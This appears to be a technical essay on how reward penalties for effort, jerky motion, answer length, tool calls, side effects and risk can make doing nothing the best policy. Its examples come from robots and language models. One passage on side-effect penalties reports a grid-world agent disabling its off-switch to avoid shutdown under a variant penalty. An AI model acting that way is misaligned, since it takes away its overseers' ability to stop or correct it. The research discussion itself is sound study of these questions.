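Suppose standing still takes 1 unit of effort per step and the skilled gait takes 2. With a penalty of 0.7 per unit of effort, standing still scores 0.37 − 0.7 = −0.33 and the skilled gait scores 1 − 1.4 = −0.40, so the robot does better by standing still. Dividing the effort by the speed and halving the weight to 0.35 leaves the skilled gait at −0.40 if its speed is 0.5, but makes the penalty for standing still infinite, because the effort is divided by zero.

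A program can't use an infinite penalty, so designers would normally add a small number to the speed before dividing. With 0.1 m/s added, standing still scores about −3.1 and the skilled gait −0.17. The added number sets the penalty for a robot that barely moves. If that number is very small, slight changes in speed near rest change the reward enormously.

The remedy works only if standing still takes some effort. Action rate and mechanical power are both zero at rest, so the penalty stays zero even when divided by a small number. A motionless robot would therefore still keep its 0.37 and avoid the penalty. The clumsy gait would do worse than before, because it is both jerky and slow. With a weight of 0.05, which keeps the skilled gait's penalty at 0.2, the clumsy gait's penalty rises from 0.6 to 1.5 and its score is −0.80. Liang and colleagues' energy bonus, which divides power by speed,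 has the same weakness at rest, and their Go1 did stop at high commanded speeds when the bonus was large.

Dividing a penalty by speed also punishes a robot for obeying a command to stand still. If the penalty is on torque, the robot could reduce it by wandering around. The designer can switch the term off when the commanded speed is low, or divide by progress in the commanded direction instead of speed, so that the robot gains nothing by pacing back and forth.

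Dividing by the *commanded* speed keeps the reward stable but loses the benefit, because for any one command the divisor is the same whether the robot moves or stands still. The term becomes an ordinary penalty whose weight grows as the command gets slower. In the example, an action-rate weight of 0.1 at 0.5 m/s becomes 0.2 at 0.25 m/s, which is above the skilled gait's break-even weight of 0.11 at that speed.

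## Do hard limits and smoother networks avoid the problem?

The remedies so far combine task reward and smoothness in one score, so a robot can trade one for the other. An engineer can instead limit one and train the robot to optimise the other, or make the network less able to produce jerky commands. A motionless robot still satisfies every cap and has perfectly smooth output, so these methods help only if something else makes it move.

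### How training enforces a cap

With a cap, training has to solve a *constrained* problem:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J is the discounted sum of the task reward, and J_C is the discounted sum of the limited quantity, such as action rate. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) converts an average limit of D per step into a limit on J_C of d = D/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a limit of 3 per step becomes 300.

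The *Lagrangian method* turns the cap into a penalty whose weight λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, changes during training. The policy maximises J − λ(J_C − d) for the current λ. The program then adjusts λ, for instance by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(action rate − cap))

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the robot exceeds the cap and falls while the robot is below it, but never drops under zero.

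### When the weight overshoots

Suppose the robot in the invented example has a cap of 3, η is 0.005 and λ starts at zero. The robot has just found the clumsy gait, which has an action rate of 6, so λ rises by 0.015 per update. The network needs time to respond, and the robot stops moving only at update 20:

| Update | Robot | λ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clumsy gait | 0 | Clumsy gait |
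| 4 | Clumsy gait | 0.06 | Standing still |
| 20 | Has just stopped | 0.30 | Standing still |
| 37 | Standing still | 0.045 | Clumsy gait |
| 40 | Standing still | 0 | Clumsy gait |

With a fixed weight of 0.30, the penalty would remain however long the robot stood still. Here the penalty disappears after 20 updates, and any forward movement then raises the score.

The robot still has to produce that movement. If it lost most of its exploration noise while λ was high, it may keep standing after the penalty has gone. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) uses a design that would guard against this, although its cap concerns safety rather than smoothness. It trained Minitaur, a 7 kg quadruped, with one multiplier for the safety limit and another for a minimum level of randomness in the policy, which keeps the noise from vanishing.

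Noise also counts toward a cap on action rate. With twelve joints and σ = 0.3, it adds 2.16, so the skilled gait measures 4.16 during training instead of 2 and exceeds the cap of 3. The engineer can avoid this by measuring action rate on the network's output before the noise is added.

If the robot recovers with the clumsy gait, it exceeds the cap and λ rises again. A smaller η gives the robot more time to improve. With η = 0.0005, λ takes 37 updates instead of 4 to pass the clumsy gait's break-even weight. Once the robot finds the skilled gait, it is below the cap, and λ falls to zero and stays there.

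This can't happen if the cap is too tight. With a cap of 1, λ rises to the skilled gait's break-even weight of about 0.32, where walking and standing still score the same. A robot that can alternate between them then meets the cap by standing still half the time.

### Caps on legged robots

Kim and colleagues avoid the Lagrangian method because it is sensitive to its settings and often makes training unstable. They add a *logarithmic barrier* to the return for each limit:

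log(d − J_C) / t

The barrier falls steeply as J_C approaches d. Its slope acts like a penalty weight of 1/(t(d − J_C)), where t controls the steepness.

The logarithm is undefined for a robot that already exceeds the limit, so the method temporarily loosens the limit to J_C + αd, where J_C is the robot's current constraint cost, d is the original limit and α is a small constant. The gap between the robot's cost and the loosened limit is then αd, so the constraint's weight stays at 1/(tαd) however long the violation lasts, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would keep growing. The full algorithm also rescales its estimates, which affects the balance between reward and constraint.

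Kim and colleagues limit joint angles, joint speeds, body contact and foot slip, among other things, but they keep action rate, second difference and torque as ordinary penalties in the reward. The reward therefore still has a break-even weight.

Two of the limits require movement:

- *Gait pattern* compares each foot's contact with a schedule, such as a trot. If the schedule puts each foot in the air half the time, a robot that stands still is wrong half the time.
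- *Foot clearance* sets a minimum for how high each foot rises in its swing, for example 0.1 m. A foot that never leaves the ground has a clearance of zero.

A robot can satisfy both by trotting on the spot, so it still needs the speed reward to travel. Kim and colleagues used the method to train six kinds of quadruped and one biped, with three reward terms and only one coefficient to adjust between robots. They present this mainly as a way to reduce engineering effort. Their work doesn't test capping the action rate, because smoothness stays in the reward.

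*CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", enforces limits by randomly ending episodes in which the robot breaks them, so the robot loses the rewards it would have collected later. The method works with PPO, a standard training algorithm, and needs few code changes. A Solo-12 quadruped trained this way learned to cross difficult terrain under limits on safety and style.

Random termination can still favour standing still early in training. Suppose every step of the clumsy gait breaks a limit on action rate and ends the episode with probability δ. With γ = 0.99, standing still has a return of 37, and the clumsy gait has a return of

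0.70 / (1 − 0.99(1 − δ))

This falls below 37 once δ exceeds about 0.9%. The skilled gait stays within the limit and keeps its return of 100. This creates the same trap as a penalty weight of 0.1, so a designer would need to start with a very small δ and raise it as the robot improves.

### A floor on the task reward

The designer can also reverse the problem, and minimise effort or action rate subject to a floor on the task reward:

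minimise J_C(π) subject to J(π) ≥ r̄/(1 − γ)

where r̄ is the lowest acceptable task reward per step. With a floor of 0.9 in the invented example, standing still fails because it earns 0.37, and the clumsy gait fails because it earns 0.70. Only the skilled gait is left.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, solve this problem with a Lagrange multiplier on the *task reward*. In per-step terms, the robot's score is

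λ(T − 0.9) − C

where T is the task reward and C the action rate. The multiplier rises as long as the robot fails at the task, so inactivity makes the task count for more. The skilled gait outscores standing still once λ exceeds 3.2, and the clumsy gait does so once λ exceeds 18. These are the reciprocals of the break-even weights, 0.32 and 0.055.

Bohez and colleagues also start λ at its maximum, so effort hardly counts at first. They divide the whole score by λ + 1 so that a large λ doesn't destabilise training. The robot can therefore learn the task before it has much reason to save effort, and the designer doesn't have to schedule when effort starts to matter.

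The floor excludes inactivity only if it is higher than the reward for standing still. A floor of 0.9 allows a speed error of up to 0.16 m/s at any commanded speed. At a commanded speed of 0.1 m/s, standing still earns 0.96, so it meets the floor.

A robot also tends to do no more than the floor requires. With a floor of 0.9, the robot in the example could slow from the commanded 0.5 m/s to 0.34 m/s if that saved effort. To get it to reach 0.45 m/s, a designer has to set the floor at 0.99. When Bohez and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk with a floor of 0.9, its task reward in the second half of each episode was 0.903, compared with 0.984 when training gave it no incentive to save effort.

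A floor on average reward still allows some inactivity. A robot that uses the skilled gait 84% of the time and stands still for the rest earns 0.9 on average. Bohez and colleagues address this by learning a separate multiplier for each state, which rises in states where the robot falls short. In their test with a target speed of 0.5 m/s, a robot trained with a single multiplier alternated between moving too slowly and too fast for much of training. State-dependent multipliers kept it closer to the target.

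### A floor compared with fixed penalties

The main experiment used a simulated Minitaur on rough ground. The task reward was its forward speed, and the cost was the power its motors drew, plus a charge when its legs hit its body. For comparison, Bohez and colleagues trained robots with fixed penalty weights and a speed reward that stopped rising at the target speed. Each result averages four training runs:

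| Target speed | Fixed weight 0.003 | Fixed weight 0.001 | Floor at the target speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.00 m/s, 36 W | 0.09 m/s, 104 W | 0.11 m/s, 127 W |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.00 m/s, 50 W | 0.36 m/s, 155 W | 0.34 m/s, 90 W |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.00 m/s, 61 W | 0.63 m/s, 251 W | 0.55 m/s, 143 W |

The robot stood still at every target speed with the larger fixed weight. It moved at all of them with the floor, and at 0.3 and 0.5 m/s it used much less power than it did with the smaller fixed weight.

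These figures also help to explain why the robot stood still. If the weight multiplies the power in the table, standing still at a target of 0.5 m/s and a weight of 0.003 scores −0.003 × 61 = −0.18. The policy trained with the floor would score up to 0.5 − 0.003 × 143 = 0.07 under the same reward. Its score could be somewhat lower, because moments below the target speed lose reward, but its average speed reward would have to drop by half before standing still scored higher. Standing still was therefore probably a local optimum, and training with the fixed weight failed to find a better policy.

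At a target of 0.1 m/s, by contrast, the reward itself favours standing still, which scores −0.11, over the policy trained with the floor, which scores at most −0.28. A floor helps in both situations because it changes both what training optimises and how training starts.

Without a limit on the speed reward, the robot stood still with a weight of 0.003 and ran at about 1.25 m/s with a weight of 0.001. None of the fixed weights Bohez and colleagues tried produced a moderate speed.

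### When the floor is out of reach

If no policy can reach the floor, λ rises to its maximum and effort has almost no effect on the score. Suppose the ground is so slippery that the robot in the example can earn at most 0.80. One gait earns 0.80 with an action rate of 40, and another earns 0.79 with an action rate of 2. Once λ exceeds 3,800, the first gait scores higher. A floor that is too high therefore brings back the shaking the designer wanted to prevent, rather than causing inactivity.

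Bohez and colleagues ran a related test on a robot that takes its target speed as an input. They trained it on targets up to 0.5 m/s, then set the target to 0.6 m/s. It reached 0.56 m/s and used 774 W, more than twice the 361 W it used at a target of 0.5 m/s. The robot went faster mainly by lengthening its strides, which made its legs collide. Because the test gave an unfamiliar target to an already trained policy, it doesn't show what happens when training itself includes an impossible minimum, but the robot again used far more effort and still fell short.

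If the multiplier λ stays at its maximum after the task reward has stopped improving, either the floor is too high to meet or training is stuck. A fixed floor may also be temporarily impossible to meet in some states, such as when a robot is still picking itself up, so the floor may have to depend on the state.

### Networks that respond smoothly

Other methods leave the reward alone and train the network to give similar actions in similar states. The underlying idea is *Lipschitz continuity*. A policy π has a Lipschitz constant K if

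‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ ≤ K‖s − s′‖

for every pair of states. A small K means that a slight error in a sensor reading can cause only a slight change in the action.

Most of these methods add a *smoothing loss* to the quantity that training minimises:

| Method | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| CAPS, temporal part | ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ |
| CAPS, spatial part | ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄)‖, where s̄ is sₜ plus random noise |
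| L2C2 | The difference between the policy's outputs at sₜ and at a random state nearby, no further away than sₜ₊₁ |
| Grad-CAPS | ‖aₜ₊₁ − 2aₜ + aₜ₋₁‖ · tanh(1/(D + ε)), where D = ‖aₜ₊₁ − aₜ₋₁‖ and ε is tiny |

CAPS, the smoothing loss of Mysore and colleagues, also penalises large action changes that the task requires. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces Grad-CAPS to address this. The Grad-CAPS loss is small when the action changes steadily and large when it zigzags.

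The factor with D is meant to stop the network from lowering the loss by shrinking all its movements. Suppose an action rises by 15 and then falls by 10. The second difference is 25 and D is 5, so their ratio is 5. A zigzag a fifth of the size has the same ratio, so shrinking the movement does not lower the loss. But the loss uses tanh(1/D) instead of 1/D to avoid huge values, and tanh(1/D) is close to 1 whenever D is well below 1. Many networks output actions between −1 and 1, where small movements give such values of D. Shrinking these movements further does lower the loss.

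*Lipschitz networks* build the limit into the network. Christmann and colleagues tested three kinds. Local SN divides the last layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch its input. Liu-Lipschitz learns a limit for every layer and penalises their product. LipsNet computes how steeply its output changes and rescales the output to a learned steepness, which can differ between states. These networks can take longer to compute an action, which matters on a robot with a small computer.

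### Why a smoothing loss may be safer

One way a reward penalty traps a robot in inactivity is by training it to shrink its exploration noise. Smoothing losses such as CAPS and Grad-CAPS avoid this because they compare the network's outputs before the noise is added.

The other advantage is that the return still measures only the task. *Improving temporal smoothness of deterministic reinforcement learning policies with continuous actions*, by De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, explains the difference for TD3, an algorithm that trains one network to predict the return and another to choose actions. With a penalty in the reward, the prediction network has to learn how jerky actions affect future reward before the action network can adjust. A smoothing loss acts on the action network directly. The predicted return for standing still then includes no credit for smoothness.

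A constant output nevertheless has a loss of zero under every method in the table. De Cooman and colleagues minimise

−(average predicted return) + λ × (action rate)

With γ = 0.99, this comes to −37 for standing still and −100 + 2λ for the skilled gait, so standing still has the lower total once λ exceeds about 32. This threshold is a hundred times the break-even weight of 0.32 because the return adds up many steps, while the smoothing term counts only one. Engineers therefore can't reuse a coefficient from a reward penalty. Training also follows small changes in the policy rather than comparing the two policies as wholes, so it can get stuck even when λ is below 32.

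The form of the loss affects this too. De Cooman and colleagues square the change in action, but CAPS, as Lee and colleagues write it, uses the unsquared distance. Like the effort penalty w|a|, the unsquared form can suppress small changes completely.

A strict limit on K works more like a cap. The skilled gait has an action rate of 2, which means the action changes by about 1.4 per step. If the state changes by 0.5 per step in the units the network receives, a network with K below 2.8 can't produce the gait.

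### What happened to performance

Christmann and colleagues report that every method made the actions smoother than an untreated network's in simulation. The effect on the return varied widely:

| Method | Quadruped following a speed command | Robot hand turning a cube | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.98 | 5,025 | 170 |
| CAPS | 5.99 | 4,421 | −117 |
| L2C2 | 5.86 | 5,190 | 192 |
| Local SN | 5.71 | 166 | −126 |
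| Liu-Lipschitz | 5.34 | 1,213 | 92 |
| LipsNet | 5.86 | 4,784 | 114 |

The quadruped kept most of its return with every method, even though its reward had no action penalty. The hand and the lander sometimes failed badly. Inactivity isn't necessarily the cause, since a lander can crash either because its engines are off or because it steers too slowly. CAPS used coefficients ten times larger on the lander than on the other two tasks, which may have contributed to its failures there.

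Christmann and colleagues also combined LipsNet with CAPS or L2C2. They report that the best combination improved smoothness by 26.8% and never lost more than 2.8% of performance. The 2.8% figure evidently excludes the lander, where the two combinations scored −304 and −281.

Lee and colleagues' experiments show a milder form of the same problem. Their agents had to follow a target that moved in a cosine wave, and a score closer to zero meant better tracking:

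| Method | Tracking score | Average change in action |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | −16.6 | 0.29 |
| CAPS | −20.7 | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAPS | −14.2 | 0.17 |

The agent with CAPS had the smoothest actions and the worst tracking because it became partly inactive, changing its actions less than the task required.

### Did a smoothing loss ever produce inactivity?

De Cooman and colleagues' results probably include a case of the problem. They tested six versions of their method on ten tasks, with five training runs each. The versions differ in how they compute the smoothing loss and how its coefficient changes during training. The version that did best overall starts smoothing only after 60% of training. It cut action rate by 66% to 99%, and its average return stayed within about 3% of ordinary TD3's.

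On the continuous mountain car, two other versions changed the return by −19% ± 41% and −20% ± 40%. These figures are what we would expect if four runs matched ordinary TD3 and the fifth had a return of zero, as a car that never uses its engine would. For one of them, the action rates also fit a fifth run whose actions barely changed. This is an inference from the averages, and the paper does not report it.

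Even if it is right, it is weak evidence that smoothing caused the inactivity. Two of the 30 smoothed runs failed, a rate of 7%. All five ordinary TD3 runs succeeded, but that would happen about 70% of the time even if ordinary TD3 failed equally often. The task also has its own effort penalty, which can keep a car inactive without smoothing. One of the two versions lowers its smoothing coefficient whenever the actions are smoother than required, much like a Lagrange multiplier. Lowering the coefficient would not have got the car moving, because the effort penalty stays in the reward.

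Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, looked at stronger smoothing. They found that the original L2C2 barely smoothed actions, for three reasons:

- It gives nearby states more weight, but when a state contains many numbers, almost every random state counts as far away. They rescaled the distance.
- Its measure of how much two outputs differ levels off for large differences, so training gets no signal where it needs one most. They chose a measure that keeps growing.
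- It averages over all states. They gave more weight to the states where the output changes most sharply.

They then varied the strength of the new loss on a simulated four-legged robot, with 20 training runs per setting. This is the most direct test of whether too much smoothing stops a robot from moving. Stronger smoothing lowered the return, which depends on speed, but the robot still learned to walk at every strength they tried.

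The experiment on a real Unitree Go2 used a tenth of the usual coefficients so that smoothing would not slow learning too much. After 8,000 of 20,000 training iterations, the robot followed commands less accurately than one trained without the new smoothing loss. By the end of training, the difference was no longer significant, and the smoothed robot used less energy. An engineer who had stopped at 8,000 iterations might have concluded that smoothing permanently reduced performance.

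Starting with a working policy reduces the risk further. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* reports fine-tuning trained policies to match an action predicted from the previous state. On a lunar lander, the smoothness score Sm fell from 0.296 to 0.227, while the return hardly changed, from 280.1 to 278.8. Fine-tuning avoids the early period before a robot has learned that moving earns reward, but a large enough coefficient could still degrade the policy later.

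### Filtering the actions

A *low-pass filter* smooths the commands after they leave the network. A simple one sends the motors

yₜ = βyₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)aₜ

where aₜ is the network's action and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.8, a command that flips between −1 and 1 at every step reaches the motors at 11% of its size. The filter deducts nothing from the reward, so it gives standing still no advantage.

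The filter delays the robot's response. With β = 0.8, a steadily rising command arrives four steps late, or 40 milliseconds at 100 steps per second. That delay can matter when a robot has to catch itself after a stumble. Christmann and colleagues point out that the filter's output also depends on past actions, so the network can't learn properly how its actions affect the robot unless it observes past actions and states. The network's raw outputs may also oscillate even more than they would without the filter.

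A filter can also make a gait harder to discover. With β = 0.8, it reduces exploration noise at the joints from 0.3 to 0.1, which almost eliminated useful leg movements in the earlier example. The engineer can increase the noise to compensate, or train without the filter and add it once the robot walks, though the policy then needs further training to adjust to the filter's delay.

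## Do limits on length, side effects and risk also reward inactivity?

Like penalties for effort and jerky motion, penalties for length, side effects and risk disappear when an agent does nothing. Developers of language models penalise long answers and calls to outside tools, safety researchers penalise side effects, and designers of robots that work near people limit the risk of a collision. The break-even condition applies to all of these, so inactivity scores higher if the penalty it avoids exceeds the task reward it gives up.

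### Length penalties for language models

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers a question. The working consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each one takes computing time. Developers therefore often subtract a length penalty during reinforcement learning:

r = c − wℓ/L

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of tokens, L is the maximum allowed, and w is the penalty weight. The inactive policy answers almost immediately, without working the problem out.

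Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on maths problems with w = 0.3 and L = 8,192. They also trained it with other rewards under the same settings. The results below are for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
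| Length penalty on all answers, after 400 steps | 86.8% | 3,279 |
| Length penalty on all answers, after 1,200 steps | 68.0% | 561 |
| Fixed bonus for short correct answers, one random seed | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Fixed bonus for short correct answers, another seed | 59.6% | 591 |
| Adaptive bonus for short correct answers | 88.4% | 2,134 |

When the length penalty applied to all answers, the model ended up writing a tenth as much, and its accuracy fell by 21 percentage points. On AIME 2025, a harder set of 30 problems, its accuracy fell from 30% to zero.

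The penalty was too small to make this the best policy. Applied to the test results, the reward formula gives 0.868 − 0.3 × 3,279/8,192 = 0.75 after 400 steps and 0.66 after 1,200 steps, compared with 0.68 for the untrained model. These values are approximate, because the token counts include the final answer and the test allowed longer answers than training did. But the penalty weight would have to be about 0.57, almost twice its actual value, for the final model to outscore the one at 400 steps. Training therefore seems to have moved the model away from a better policy it had already reached.

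Lee and colleagues attribute this to their training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm reinforces each answer according to

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards differ only in the length penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels w, so lowering w from 0.3 to 0.01 doesn't reduce how strongly training reinforces the shortest wrong answer. In a group of 16, A can't exceed about 3.9, although the paper describes it as growing without limit when the lengths become similar.

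The experiments broadly support this explanation. Accuracy collapsed under all eight rewards that included a continuous length term for wrong answers, even one with a weight of 0.01. It collapsed in only one of six other runs. However, the printed formula for the runs with the smallest weights penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, which contradicts the paper's text. If the code followed the formula, those runs need a different explanation.

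### Penalising only correct answers

A common remedy is to penalize length only when the answer is correct. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the standard form, a reward of 1 − γℓ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, where γ is a small weight on the length ℓ.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a model solves a hard problem in 10% of attempts, with a length penalty of 0.2 for its working. If the penalty applies to every attempt, an attempt earns 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 on average, so giving up immediately scores higher. If it applies only to correct answers, an attempt earns 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 on average, and giving up earns 0. But on a multiple-choice question with four options, an instant guess earns about 0.25, which is still more than the attempt. Like multiplying a robot's speed reward by a smoothness factor, limiting the penalty to correct answers works fully only if inactivity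 earns no task reward.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared the two versions and found that restricting the length reward to correct answers gave higher average accuracy and shorter answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, though, the restricted version collapsed with one of two seeds. When all the answers in a group are correct, they too differ only in length, so the algorithm again amplifies small differences.

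The adaptive version starts the bonus at a weight of 0.02 and raises it by 2% at a time. If average accuracy drops by two percentage points or more over 100 steps, the weight shrinks by 5% instead. The length that counts as short also follows the recent average length of correct answers. With these adjustments, overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The fixed bonus also stayed fairly stable with one seed, so a single stable run is only modest evidence that the adaptive version is safer.

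Other methods delay the penalty until the model can do the task. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) applies it only when the share of correct answers in a group reaches a threshold. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Short-RL turns the penalty off if accuracy drops, and Light-R1 limits the bonus for brevity to prevent a "length collapse" early in training.

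### When shorter answers cost nothing

Much of a reasoning model's working is unnecessary, so a length penalty can remove a lot of it before accuracy suffers. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using several weights for the length penalty. On the training problems, the models used up to 50% fewer tokens than at the start, with the same accuracy. Smaller weights saved fewer tokens but raised accuracy.

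*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, used the simplest penalty, which cuts off any answer that exceeds a length limit. Answers became over 70% shorter, and accuracy was higher than with earlier methods. The paper attributes previous losses of accuracy to poor optimisation rather than to overly simple penalties. This fits the calculation above, in which the collapsed model scored below an earlier one under its own reward.

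*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) generated several answers to each question and found that choosing the one with the shortest reasoning instead of the longest raised average accuracy by up to 34.5 percentage points. Comparing answers to the same question controls for its difficulty, but a model may write more because an attempt is going wrong, so cutting a long attempt short wouldn't necessarily have made it correct.

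A model can also stop reasoning without any length penalty, so a collapse in answer length doesn't by itself show that a penalty caused it. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO reduced answers to almost nothing. Adding both a reward for good reasoning steps and a length penalty kept the length stable, but with the reward alone, answers grew without limit.

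### Charges for using tools

A language model may call a search engine, a translator or a program while it works on a question. Each call takes time and money, so some developers subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each one. Under the inactive policy, the model makes no calls and answers from what it already knows.

Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Translate-R1*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, which could have a question translated up to twice. They divided 22 languages into groups by how many people use them online. The table shows multiple-choice questions, with tool use as a share of the two possible calls:

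| Training | Score, low-resource languages | Tool use | Score, high-resource languages | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 1.4% | 82.3 | 0.0% |
| Free translation | 76.0 | 66.2% | 82.3 | 77.2% |
| Charge of 0.1 per call | 48.7 | 1.4% | 82.0 | 0.3% |
| Conditional charge | 74.5 | 47.5% | 80.7 | 19.7% |

Compared with free translation, ignoring the translator barely lowered the model's score for languages such as English and French, but lowered it by 27 points for languages such as Hausa and Zulu.

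Avoiding the translator was not the best policy for these questions, because translation raised the average reward by 0.27, while the penalty for even two calls on every question would be only 0.2. The model made almost no calls before training, so it started close to inactivity, like a robot whose first policy is to stand. It also trained on all the languages together, and it may have learned from the questions it could already read to avoid the translator everywhere.

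Comparing only correct answers didn't solve the problem. OTC, a method that favours the correct answers with the fewest calls, scored 50.2 on the low-resource questions. If the model guesses correctly without understanding the question, OTC treats the guess as the most efficient answer and discourages the translations the model needs. Jayarao and colleagues apply their penalty only if enough of the attempts without translation succeed, so one lucky guess doesn't trigger it. *LightSearcher* (2025) similarly penalises extra search calls only on questions the model can answer from its own knowledge.

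Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, retrained models of three sizes with OTC. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, fell to 0.01 tool calls per attempt after step 300. The two smaller models kept using tools. On GAIA, a set of long research tasks, they made 39% to 50% fewer calls with no loss of accuracy. But on HotpotQA, where a question typically requires combining two facts, the smallest model's success rate fell from 45.2% to 30.6% as its calls dropped from 2.89 to 0.77 per question.

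Their own reward multiplies the value of the answer by an efficiency factor:

1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))

u = (calls made) / (calls budgeted) + (share of the required evidence not found)

The program counts repeated calls twice, and a separate model sets each question's budget before training. An attempt without calls finds no evidence, so u and the efficiency factor both equal 1. It earns nothing if its answer is wrong, and no more than a correct attempt that used its whole budget and found all the evidence if its answer is right. The researchers also add one successful example with tool calls to each group, so that the algorithm has a tool-using attempt for comparison when every new attempt avoids the tools. None of the three models stopped using tools. In its most economical mode, the largest raised its GAIA score from 51.3% to 57.4% while halving its calls.

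A reward can discourage tools even if it doesn't favour zero calls over one. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that can run code to crop or enlarge parts of an image. Its original reward included an efficiency score, weighted at 0.2, which gave full marks for either zero calls or one. The model stopped using the tool altogether. According to the paper, making a call also led to a check on the cropped image, which made a separate consistency reward harder to earn.

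The revised reward gives no efficiency reward for zero calls and adds a bonus for using the tool at all. From these two terms, one call earns 0.2, the maximum of eight calls earns 0.1, and zero calls earn nothing. The model started using the tool again, but the reward now also favours making a call on questions that don't need one.

Removing the penalty for tool calls can cause the opposite failure, in which a model makes too many. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a chemistry model earned reward for making the right calls and lost nothing for extra ones. It made 18.33 calls per question where 3.15 were needed, and in 97% of attempts it used up its allowance without answering. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), by contrast, a model for questions about images reduced its tool use to about 2% under ordinary reinforcement learning, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%. This model didn't need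 the tool, so it wasn't inactive in the sense used for robots, which includes failing the task.

### Side-effect penalties and the inaction baseline

A robot that has to fetch a box may break a vase on the way if breaking it doesn't lower the robot's reward. A side-effect penalty discourages such damage without requiring designers to list everything the robot could break. The penalty depends on how the world differs from a *baseline*, usually what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

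Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, described in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It measures how much harder it has become to reach other states:

d = average over states s of max(0, R(b, s) − R(x, s))

Here x is the current state, b is the baseline state, and R is higher when the robot can get from one state to another more quickly. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so d rises.

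Turner and colleagues introduced *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP = R(s, a) − (λ / scale) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one possible scale, the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing. If a is ∅, every difference between Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is zero, so doing nothing has no penalty by definition.

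Because AUP uses an absolute value, it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. One of Turner and colleagues' tests is a small grid world in which the agent can disable its off-switch. The agent left the switch alone under full AUP but disabled it under a variant that penalised only losses, because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce what the agent can achieve.

An invented example shows when such a penalty makes an agent do nothing. Suppose the direct route to a goal earns 1.0 but breaks a vase, for an impact of 2. A detour earns 0.9 with an impact of 0.2, and doing nothing earns 0 with no impact. The detour scores highest for λ between about 0.06 and 4.5, and doing nothing scores highest only above 4.5. This range is wide because the agent can do the task with little impact. If the task were to demolish a wall, every way of doing it would have a large impact, and a much smaller λ would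 make the agent do nothing.

Researchers often treat inactivity as a safe default because they assume the designer may have specified the reward wrongly. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), points out that correcting the reward doesn't help if the agent has already made the corrected goal impossible to achieve. An agent that has done nothing has usually left more options open. A designer can therefore start with a large λ and lower it until the agent acts. If λ starts small, the agent may break the vase before the designer notices the mistake.

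The grid-world results suggest that the penalty needn't prevent useful action. AUP passed all five side-effect tests, whereas an agent without the penalty failed three. The thesis describes AUP's behaviour as conservative and effective. These worlds are small enough for an algorithm to learn the value of every action, so the results are weak evidence about a large network that has stopped exploring.

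The wrong baseline can also give the agent a reason to undo its work. In one test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If the baseline is inactivity since the start of the episode, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a side effect. The agent can remove this penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. AUP with this baseline failed the test. Standard AUP compares each action with doing nothing from the present moment, and once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact.

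That version fails when inactivity is dangerous. A car on a winding road crashes if it stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent is not penalized for side effects that would also occur in the baseline, so this car could, without penalty, cause any damage that the crash would have caused. They suggest a baseline such as following the road, but acknowledge that such baselines are hard to define for tasks in general.

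### Limits on risk

Safe reinforcement learning usually gives the agent a separate cost for dangerous events and caps its total. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used set of test problems, one cost is

cost = 1 if speed > limit, otherwise 0

Other tasks add a penalty for touching a pillar, entering a hazardous area or knocking over a vase. A motionless robot avoids them all, as long as it starts outside the hazards and no moving object hits it.

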